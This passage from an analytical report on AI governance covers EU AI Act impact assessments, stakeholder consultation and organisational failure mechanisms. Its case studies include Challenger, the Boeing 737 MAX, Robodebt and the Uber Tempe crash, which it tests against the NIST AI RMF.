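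The deployer's assessment must describe six things: how it will use the system; for how long and how often; which groups of people the use is likely to affect; what specific harms they risk; how human oversight will work; and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. These requirements are more specific than most of the AI RMF. The council, for example, would have to write down that caseworkers can overrule the model. If managers later banned overruling, the council would have to correct that part of the assessment, though Article 27 leaves it to the deployer to notice such changes.

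Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to consult anyone. The Act mentions consultation only in its explanatory text, where *Recital 96* says that deployers "could", "where appropriate", involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but create no duties of their own. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position included a stronger rule, which would have required larger deployers to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and to give outside bodies six weeks to respond.

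After completing the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard questionnaire. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for approval or to show applicants the results, and it sets no level of harm that would rule out deployment. A separate registration rule requires public authorities to enter a summary in an EU database, so a housing applicant could learn something about the council's assessment, but a loan applicant would have no similar way to learn about a private bank's.

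Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, and people can demand an explanation of the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. They can also complain to the authority, which has the power to take a system off the market, but a complaint doesn't oblige it to do so.

These duties start to apply in December 2027. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them during this year's amendments to the Act. But Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists "greater allowances" for them among the reforms, and EDRi says deployers can cross-refer to the impact assessments they already do under data-protection law. EDRi worries that deployers could use this as a shortcut, reducing a review of all fundamental rights to a review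 of privacy.

That concern is reasonable, because a wrongful refusal of housing isn't mainly a privacy problem. But the older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is stronger on consultation. It requires an organisation to seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives, "where appropriate" and subject to commercial confidentiality. A council that took that duty seriously would consult more people than one that followed Article 27 alone.

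### How organisations involve outsiders in practice

Companies involve outsiders more than they used to, but usually late and through intermediaries. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Before 2022, practitioners recognised that they ought to engage with users, but the studies contain little evidence that they did. Since 2023, more studies have described companies that ask users to test systems, audit them or try to provoke bad behaviour. User researchers often act as go-betweens, and teams typically involve users after settling the core features.

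The three outside groups that appear most often in these studies are end users, specialists such as doctors, and the contractors who label training data. People affected by a system they don't use are not among them. This may not matter much for a chatbot, since its users are often the people at risk. In the bank's case, a company could do everything the review describes as progress by talking to loan officers, without consulting any loan applicants.

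The obstacles are mostly practical. In two of the studies, companies' own teams wanted specialists to help evaluate a model, but the attempts failed because the timetables didn't match and there was too little money. In every healthcare study in the review, privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because restrictions on collecting demographic data make them harder to find. Managers are often reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders.

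Deng and colleagues don't give overall figures for how many companies involve outsiders or how often. They also left out studies of only public-sector developers or only end users, so the review has little on councils and mostly covers what people inside companies think of their own efforts.

There is modest evidence that participation changes systems. Users who test a product find unusual failures that internal teams might miss, and user researchers have turned people's experiences with language models into specific feedback for engineers. In two studies, work on making models explainable gained support within companies once customers visibly asked for it. That influence came from customers, but the loan model vendor's customer is the bank, and applicants have no contract with the vendor that they could threaten to cancel.

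Showing that participation is only for display is harder, since few companies would admit it to an interviewer. The timing of the consultation offers a clue. If a company consults people after fixing the core features, they can influence details but not the system's purpose, however sincerely the company listens. Some organisations have set up review boards that could bring in outside views earlier, but Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

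Practitioners don't seem to see giving affected people a say as a priority. Ackerman (2025), in *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, surveyed 44 professionals who work with large North American organisations, and 86% thought their organisation's responsible-AI framework needed improvement to deal with AI agents. When asked which parts needed improvement, they chose stakeholder engagement least often. They may have thought engagement was already working well, but they also hardly mentioned it in their written answers. The result is only suggestive because the sample is small, about 60% of it came from the technology industry, and Ackerman recruited through professional networks.

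### Objections to giving people more say

The evidence suggests that even a conscientious team needs to ask affected people what they want. Deng and colleagues describe a survey that compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the US public. The public gave more priority to transparency, accountability and privacy, while practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of a system's performance. This difference makes the bank's data scientists a poor substitute for its applicants, although it doesn't show that either group's priorities are right. It also means that asking applicants might not lead to the answer that advocates of fairness expect.

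Cost is a more serious objection, especially for small firms. NIST attaches the condition "when properly resourced" to the benefits of broader input. But for a large deployer, the cost per application can be small. If the bank held two evening meetings and paid 20 past applicants $150 each per meeting, it would spend $6,000. Recruitment, a facilitator and a written report at $24,000 would bring the total to $30,000, or $1.50 for each of the 20,000 applications it receives in a year. A start-up with 200 customers couldn't spread the cost as widely, which is a good reason to scale the duty to the number of people at risk and the severity of the harm.

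Companies also worry about trade secrets, and banks about fraud, since a panel that knew exactly what raised a score could help people cheat. But to choose between settings A and B, applicants need to know how many people in each group the bank would wrongly refuse, and those figures don't reveal how the model calculates a score. Confidentiality agreements can cover more sensitive material, but they make it harder for representatives to report back to the people they represent. Where the law protects the data itself, as with patients' records, an organisation may have to show outsiders summaries or artificial examples instead.

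A related doubt is whether lay people can understand the choices. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) address this by matching how information is presented to what different groups need to know, and illustrate their method with an application for life insurance. They argue that experts alone can miss problems that arise only when people use a system, and that people with different standpoints should negotiate the outcome when values conflict. They do not test whether such negotiation leads to better systems.

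One worry is consultation fatigue, where the same few charities and community groups get so many requests for unpaid advice that they stop answering. More consultation of the usual kind would make this worse. Organisations could reduce the burden by paying people, sharing findings with others that use similar systems, and asking only while a decision is still open. They should also tell participants what they changed, because people who never find out have little reason to take part again.

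The most difficult objection is that nobody can speak for "the applicants". They have never met, they want different things, and an advocacy group offering to represent them may have its own agenda. The bank could draw a panel at random from past applicants, including people it refused. But in the example of settings A and B, nine in ten reliable applicants belong to the majority group, so a random panel of 20 would have about two minority members. If people voted for the setting that gave them the best chance of a loan, setting A would win easily. Giving affected people a joint decision would then lead to the worse outcome for the minority.

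The bank could reserve half the seats for minority applicants, but then the allocation of seats would largely determine the result, and someone has to decide on it. This doesn't justify leaving applicants out, since the executives who would otherwise choose represent none of them. But it does mean that joint decisions work best where people already have a legitimate way to choose representatives. German employees, for example, elect works councils, and an employer generally needs the council's agreement, or a conciliation board's ruling, before introducing technology that can monitor staff. One of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that this tradition had helped to establish ethical frameworks for AI in German companies. Loan and housing applicants have no equivalent body, so the most that an organisation could arrange soon is probably to consult them before it decides.

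## How do organisations fail while following their own procedures?

An organisation whose staff follow its procedures and mean no harm can still cause a disaster if the procedures check the wrong thing, or if the people who know about a danger have no influence over the decision.

Researchers outside AI have studied such failures for decades. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another. Another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, explained how NASA came to accept a known fault in the space shuttle. The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of whole systems. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has studied who takes the blame when automated systems fail.

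Two papers from 2026 apply this research to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues identify four mechanisms that tend to precede disasters: production pressure, false assurance, structural secrecy and weak independence. Kroll and colleagues list six "unlearned lessons": organisations misjudge risk, reward the wrong things, are always rushing, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators. They also discuss symbolic compliance. Combining the two overlapping lists gives six mechanisms and the principle that safe components do not guarantee a safe system.

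### Six mechanisms

The hypothetical bank that wants to launch a loan model could run into all six.

- Production pressure is the push to deliver on time and at low cost, which puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution. The bank has announced a launch date. An analyst who wants two more weeks of testing now has to show that the model is dangerous, while nobody has to show that it is safe.
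- False assurance means treating the absence of past disasters, or a passed test, as proof of safety. The bank's last five models caused no scandal, so it tests the sixth less thoroughly.
- Structural secrecy is the way division of labour and hierarchy keep risk information from those who could act on it. The analyst writes 12 pages about the reliable borrowers whom the model refuses. A manager cuts them to a paragraph, and the executive who approves the launch sees a green box on a slide. Nobody has lied.
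- Weak independence is the condition in which those who check a system depend on those who want it released. The analyst works for the lending division, whose head has promised the launch to the board.
- Displaced responsibility means shifting blame for a system's failure onto operators or users who could not have prevented it. The bank gives loan officers 90 seconds to check each score, then disciplines them for the errors they miss.
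- Symbolic compliance means producing the documents and committees a framework asks for without changing decisions. The bank's AI ethics committee meets every month and has never delayed anything.

### How NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these joints, with the second as a backup. The designers didn't expect hot gas to touch either ring.

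The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, traced the problem back almost a decade.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Pressure opened the joint instead of tightening it. NASA engineers warned of catastrophic failure. | Morton Thiokol, the contractor, doubted that this mattered much. NASA later fitted larger rings but kept the basic design. |
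| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. | They left the damage out of the top-level review before the third flight. |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the second ring might not work as a backup. | They reclassified the joint as having no backup and kept flying. |
| March 1984 | After more damage, engineers calculated a maximum loss of 0.090 inches. A test ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. | They approved the next flight and accepted that gas might reach the rings. |
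| January 1985 | The coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), caused problems in four joints. | An 18-page analysis discussed temperature. The one-page version for top managers didn't. |
| April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. The predicted maximum was 0.070. | A project manager imposed a launch constraint, which is a formal reason not to fly, and waived it for six flights in a row. |

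The original standard allowed no gas to touch the space shuttle's O-rings. By 1984, it allowed gas to burn away part of a ring as long as enough remained to seal. Each safe return made the looser standard look reasonable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a practice that violates a safety norm comes to seem normal because it repeatedly does no visible harm.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the process to "a kind of Russian roulette". The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last one were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38%.

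According to Barkett and colleagues, Vaughan concluded that the managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe, because their organisation had kept giving them reasons to think so. She rejected the idea that they knowingly risked lives.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof shifted from showing that the launch was safe to showing that it was unsafe. The forecast for the morning was about 26°F (−3°C), and Morton Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. In a teleconference, one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another said that NASA wouldn't be able to launch until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. A senior executive told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund then dropped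 his objection.

Under NASA's normal rules, contractors had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly. Robert Lund, vice president of engineering at the contractor Morton Thiokol, told the Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident that the engineers had instead tried to prove the motor would fail, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Nobody could have proved that, because damaged O-rings had held on earlier flights.

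The engineers' case would have been stronger if someone had compared the flights with ring damage to those without it. The managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no clear pattern. All 4 flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

The two senior officials responsible for the launch knew nothing about the engineers' objection, the launch constraint or the six waivers. A project manager had decided not to report the objection to more senior managers. The formal reviews had all taken place on schedule, but the commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the "several inches of paper" documenting them. It judged that the officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

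NASA also had a safety programme, but nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. At the centre in charge of the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. The Presidential Commission also found that in 1983 NASA had stopped requiring the centre to report flight-safety problems to the next level of management. The official who proposed the change later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

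### Self-certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the 2010s Boeing needed to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. It chose to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because this was faster and cheaper than developing a new plane. Airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. At first MCAS was supposed to act only in rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable.

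Faulty sensor readings triggered the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The software repeatedly forced each plane's nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work for it. Boeing staff did much of the safety analysis for the MAX. An international review found that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees and that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, who knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019).

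Delegation makes some sense, because Boeing's engineers know its planes better than anyone else does. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the reviewers as saying that, with adequate FAA oversight, delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". It becomes dangerous when the regulator knows too little to question the work it has delegated. According to Barkett and colleagues, congressional investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers.

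The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the certifiers had followed the process for changes to an existing aircraft. The process worked for individual changes, but it didn't adequately cover their cumulative effects, how systems work together, or how pilots react. The reviewers warned that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

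The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with FAA rules. The committee's staff concluded that if a "compliant airplane" could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

The MAX was only partly a case of people following the rules, however. The international reviewers also found that the certifiers had not applied, or had only partly applied, some of the available rules on system integration and human factors. The House investigators accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, which looks more like concealment than sincere error. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline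 Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The MAX is therefore the better example of weak independence, but Challenger better illustrates normalisation without bad intentions.

False assurance also contributed. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had already worked well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about those differences.

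Information also got lost between crews. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS forced down the nose of the same plane, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would disable it. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next crew didn't know about them and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea.

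### Blaming the operator

Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Kroll and colleagues write that the crash resulted mainly from the interaction between the autopilot and the crew, which no certification covered. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so only the pilots were left to blame.

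Organisations often assign a person to catch automation errors. This tends to work badly because people who only watch a machine become complacent and lose track of what it is doing, as in Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018. The arrangement still protects the organisation, which can blame that person for the next error.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the plane's nose went down by itself. A second MAX crashed four months later. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that aircraft designs rely as little as possible on pilots to reduce a hazard. Operators can sometimes prevent such accidents, as the off-duty pilot did on the earlier Lion Air flight. But an organisation that relies on operators needs evidence that an ordinary one, with ordinary training, would also catch the error while several alarms were going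 off.

### Compliance without effect

Symbolic compliance usually begins with a sensible rule. A regulator can't watch every decision, so it asks for a document. Managers then reward staff for finishing the document, and staff learn to write it quickly, sometimes after the real decision. Kroll and colleagues compare this to the way companies produced only the minimum paperwork on sexual harassment, and add that the reasons can be fairly innocent, such as a fear of seeming to underperform.

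An organisation can have risk procedures in place, run a good test and then override the result. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that higher interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and it responded by changing assumptions in the bank's risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

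Appointing an official critic may not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality. If a framework required a critic at every launch meeting, the other attendees could easily ignore that person.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

When every component works to specification and an accident still happens, Leveson looks for the cause in how the components interact. On this view, safety is an emergent property of the whole system and can't be found by testing each part alone. Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow and thinks engineers can identify hazardous states of the whole system and design controls against them.

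The shuttle's backup ring shows how an interaction between parts can make a risk calculation wrong. Suppose each ring failed once in 100 flights. If the failures were independent, both rings would fail together once in 10,000 flights (1/100 × 1/100). But the joint movement that let gas past the first ring could also pull the second away from its seat. If it always did, the joint would fail once in 100 flights, as often as it would without a backup.

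A bank can score loan applicants wrongly even when each of its systems works as intended. Suppose its fraud filter sends people who have recently moved house to a manual check, which most of them pass, and its loan model treats a manual check as a sign of risk. The manual check is reasonable, and the loan model performs well on its own test data. But when the bank connects the two systems, honest applicants who have just moved get lower scores.

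NIST is aware of the problem and warns, in its introduction to the MAP function, that later decisions and conditions can undermine good intentions from earlier in a system's life. MEASURE 2.3 calls for evidence of performance under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". A careful bank would take this to mean testing the filter and the model together, but a less careful one could test the model alone on recent applications.

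### What the frameworks require against each mechanism

Each of the six mechanisms has some counterpart in the frameworks. The EU entries concern high-risk systems and won't apply before December 2027.

| Mechanism | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act | What they don't require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Executives take responsibility for risk decisions (GOVERN 2.3), policies foster a "safety-first mindset" (GOVERN 4.1), and someone determines whether to proceed (MANAGE 1.1) | ISO: top management sets policy and assigns responsibilities. EU: the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A safety function with the power to stop a release |
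| False assurance | The organisation regularly assesses whether its metrics are appropriate and its controls work (MEASURE 1.2) | ISO: internal audits. EU: thresholds set before testing, and monitoring after sale | An independent check when an organisation loosens its own limits |
| Structural secrecy | Lines of communication are clear (GOVERN 2.1), and practices enable testing, identifying incidents and sharing information (GOVERN 4.3) | ISO: a way for staff to report concerns. EU: incident reporting and a written account of who is responsible for what | A guarantee that a serious objection reaches the person who approves the release |
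| Weak independence | Assessors are independent, or are internal experts who weren't front-line developers (MEASURE 1.3) | ISO: a certification company that the organisation pays. EU: for most uses, the provider's own assessment | For most systems, an assessor who doesn't depend on the organisation |
| Displaced responsibility | Policies define roles in human oversight (GOVERN 3.2), and someone has responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves (MANAGE 2.4) | ISO: assigned responsibilities. EU: overseers who can override the system and have the competence, training and authority to do so | Proof that overseers can catch errors at their normal workload |
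| Symbolic compliance | The organisation evaluates whether its testing is effective (MEASURE 2.13) | ISO: auditors compare documents with practice. EU: authorities can demand documents and logs | Evidence that a finding has ever changed a decision |

NASA in 1986 could plausibly have claimed to meet several of these subcategories. It had documented levels of responsibility (GOVERN 2.1), a senior official in charge of the decision (GOVERN 2.3), reliability staff who hadn't designed the boosters (MEASURE 1.3) and a formal decision about whether to fly (MANAGE 1.1). GOVERN 4.3 might have helped, because NASA needed to share information such as the waivers and the objection. But NASA already had rules for reporting launch constraints to the next level of management, and the project office didn't follow them.

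MEASURE 2.6 rightly calls for the organisation to demonstrate that a system is safe before deployment, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act has a similar effect. NASA's rules also required proof of safety, but on the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. A written rule on the burden of proof can easily fail when everyone making the decision answers to people who want to launch.

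The missing safety function would need both the authority to stop a release and enough independence to use it. The NASA officials on the teleconference said they wouldn't launch against Thiokol's recommendation, so the company effectively had a veto, but it gave that up within half an hour. Thiokol's contract with NASA was worth an estimated $800 million when it was awarded, and its managers had good reason to keep their customer happy.

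### Staff use of unapproved AI

In all six mechanisms, the organisation at least knows it is using AI. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) examines cases where it doesn't. The paper calls tools that employees use without approval "shadow AI". For example, a civil servant might paste a confidential letter into a public chatbot. An employee can adopt a tool in minutes, whereas a government policy takes months or years, and there may be no department responsible for managing the tool's use in the meantime.

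Their July 2026 paper lists ten causes of failure and rates how well five frameworks cover each one. The frameworks are the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, two cybersecurity frameworks and COBIT, a framework for governing information technology. A rating of "full" means explicit operational controls or accountability structures, "partial" means general guidance that needs substantial adaptation, and "none" means no relevant provision. The paper rates all five frameworks "none" for shadow AI.

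The authors write that they verified the ratings against the frameworks' texts. For the AI RMF, several don't match the text of NIST's Core.

| Cause of failure | Published rating | What the AI RMF contains | Rating the text supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of unapproved AI | None | An inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) and staff training (GOVERN 2.2) | Partial |
| AI spreads faster than rules | Partial, citing "GV.OC-04" | No such code. GOVERN 1.5 covers periodic review | Partial, for a different reason |
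| No policy for buying AI | Full | Policies on risks from third parties (GOVERN 6.1), but no criteria for choosing a vendor | Partial |
| Opaque decisions | Full, citing an "Explain function" | No such function. MEASURE 2.9 covers explaining the model | Full or partial |

GV.OC-04 is a code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and covers the services that outsiders expect from an organisation. Salahuddin and colleagues also contradict their own table by listing the lack of clear responsibility for staff use of AI among the problems that no framework addresses. The table rates all five frameworks "partial" on that problem.

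These mistakes make the ratings unreliable. The AI RMF gets too little credit in one row and probably too much in another. But the paper's point about shadow AI is largely right. An inventory finds the systems that people are willing to report. It would turn up the hypothetical bank's forgotten marketing model, because the marketing department had no reason to hide it. It would probably miss an employee's use of a private chatbot account to summarise loan files, and nothing in GOVERN 1.6 calls for the bank to look for that.

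The paper cites a 2025 survey by UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. UpGuard sells cybersecurity products, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but even a much lower rate of unapproved use would leave many organisations with an incomplete inventory of the AI tools in use.

### Objections to learning from disasters

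Accident histories cover only cases that ended in an accident, which makes it hard to tell what caused them. Suppose researchers study ten failed AI projects and find production pressure in nine of them. If nine in ten AI projects are under such pressure, it is no more common among the failures and may have played no part. If only half are, projects under pressure fail nine times as often as the others. Researchers can't tell which is true without looking at successful projects too. NASA's managers made much the same mistake when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings.

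Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review makes the mechanisms more credible, but it probably doesn't solve the selection problem, because it collected studies that already applied the idea of normalisation.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected most strongly to launching Challenger, admitted the night before that he couldn't quantify his concern. On one earlier flight, gas had leaked past an O-ring in a booster joint at 75°F, which seemed to count against the theory that cold was to blame. But hindsight doesn't explain everything, because NASA's own engineers had warned in writing about the joint eight years earlier, and NASA already had the data it needed to compare damaged and undamaged flights.

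The best counterexamples are organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Kroll and colleagues describe research on these "high-reliability organisations", which treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to assign blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put aviation's record in 2019 at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The FAA's certification process helped achieve that record, so production pressure and delegated checks don't always lead to disaster.

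This is good evidence against the idea that organisations inevitably drift towards failure, but it may not transfer easily to a bank or a housing council. A crash destroys an airline's plane, kills its crew and frightens away its customers, so the airline has strong reasons of its own to prevent one. When a bank's model wrongly refuses someone, the bank loses one customer, who may never find out that the model was wrong. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about large technology companies, which are very good at preventing outages because their business depends on it.

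The objections rule out any estimate of how often compliant organisations fail, and they weaken the claim that the six mechanisms caused each disaster. But Challenger alone still establishes that an organisation can complete its reviews while the decisive information is left out of them. The objections also don't affect the gaps in the frameworks, which anyone can check against the texts.

It is still uncertain whether AI companies are drifting in the same way. Barkett and colleagues think they are, but admit that "consistency is not proof". AI developers talk about safety far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and an odd answer from a model is harder to interpret than a burnt rubber ring. They propose looking at what prompts companies to change their safety policies. Loosening them after competitors' moves would point to normalisation, while revising them in response to new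 safety findings would point to learning.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision gives a mixed result on this test. The company cited competition as its reason for dropping its commitment on acceptable risk, but it also added risk reports and outside review, which it would have had little reason to do if it were simply lowering its standards.

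## What do documented deployment failures show about the frameworks?

In the failures described here, people inside the organisation usually saw signs of trouble before the harm happened. Following NIST's AI RMF in good faith would probably have prevented some of that harm. But in one case officials were already breaking a clearer rule than any of NIST's, and in others the framework contains no rule that would have made anyone stop.

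One way to test a framework against a past failure is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the organisation had followed the framework in good faith, with the information it had at the time. The answer is always partly a guess. Australia's Robodebt scheme and a fatal crash involving an Uber test car happened before NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic could have used the framework before their more recent failures, but were not required to.

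These cases can't show how often frameworks fail. A bank that finds a dangerous flaw and cancels a launch rarely publishes a report, so the public record contains many more failures than successes. The evidence also varies in quality. A royal commission investigated Robodebt and a federal agency investigated the Uber crash, while most of what outsiders know about OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves.

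### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. The benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the government relied on annual income figures from the tax office and, where it had no better evidence, spread them evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads this income to A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person then seems to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits, and the government demands money back.

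The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued by the government that set up the inquiry, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

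Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The EU AI Act probably wouldn't cover it, because the Act's explanatory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. But the main mistakes would have been the same with a learned model. Officials chose a poor stand-in for what they needed to know, much as US health systems used cost as a stand-in for illness. They then acted on the output at scale and left the people affected to prove it wrong. Kroll and colleagues define an AI system broadly enough to include choices like these, along with the incentives and review procedures around the software. Complexity, a common excuse, can't explain why the scheme lasted more than four years, because anyone with a calculator could check the method.

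The warnings started before the scheme was launched. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Department of Human Services described the plan in a June 2014 minute without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commissioner found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time.

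Structural secrecy seems to explain the failure up to this point, since one department had the advice and another was developing the scheme, but it can't explain the next few years. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the scheme continued despite several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the government kept using averaging for everyone else.

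Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the preface by the Robodebt commissioner, Catherine Holmes. She describes a rushed implementation and public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers looking for savings, which is a form of production pressure. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. This makes Robodebt very different from Challenger, where the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

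The Robodebt scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government then reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and the prime minister apologised.

Several parts of the AI RMF would have applied. To follow them, the department would have had to understand the legal requirements (GOVERN 1.1), check whether average income is a valid measure of fortnightly income (MAP 2.3), and include the results of appeals in its evaluation of the scheme (MEASURE 3.3). An honest team that did any of this properly would probably have stopped the scheme or demanded better evidence before raising a debt. But the Social Security Act already made the method unlawful, and voluntary guidance would hardly have stopped officials who were prepared to hide a breach of that law.

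Many of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern how bad news reaches the people in charge. For example:

- Legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should accompany the proposal when it goes to Cabinet ministers.
- If an agency decides to leave legal advice in draft, it should record the reasons within three months.
- Officials should bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of the head of the department.

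These are much more precise than GOVERN 4.3, under which an organisation has practices for sharing information but can decide which information must reach whom. The commission also wanted agencies to consult frontline staff and advocacy groups while designing new programmes, and to make their algorithms available to independent experts.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

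The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and each time the label changed it discarded her earlier positions. It could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. The company relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone.

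Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, because its operators routinely met them and it trained operators for this. It also knew that some operators broke its rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 who had done so, then dismissed nine and retrained the others. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. With so little checking, the true number of operators who broke the rule was probably higher than 18.

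Meanwhile, Uber was removing other protections. It switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Uber reasoned that a new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking easy enough for one person to do both jobs. Each decision had a plausible explanation, but together they left a single person as the last safeguard.

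Production pressure is the clearest mechanism of failure in the Uber case. Safety oversight also had weak independence, because Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. Blaming the operator was partly justified, because investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash. But they also cited research showing that people who monitor automation become more complacent as it gets more reliable, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop paying attention.

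Uber would probably have prevented this death if it had followed the AI RMF in good faith. MEASURE 2.6 calls for evidence that a system is safe, and a careful safety analysis would have covered the case where the software and the operator both miss a pedestrian. But Uber could have claimed that its existing instructions met GOVERN 3.2, on roles in human oversight, since they told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Even the stricter wording of Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, might not have helped, because the operator had completed the training and could take control at any time.

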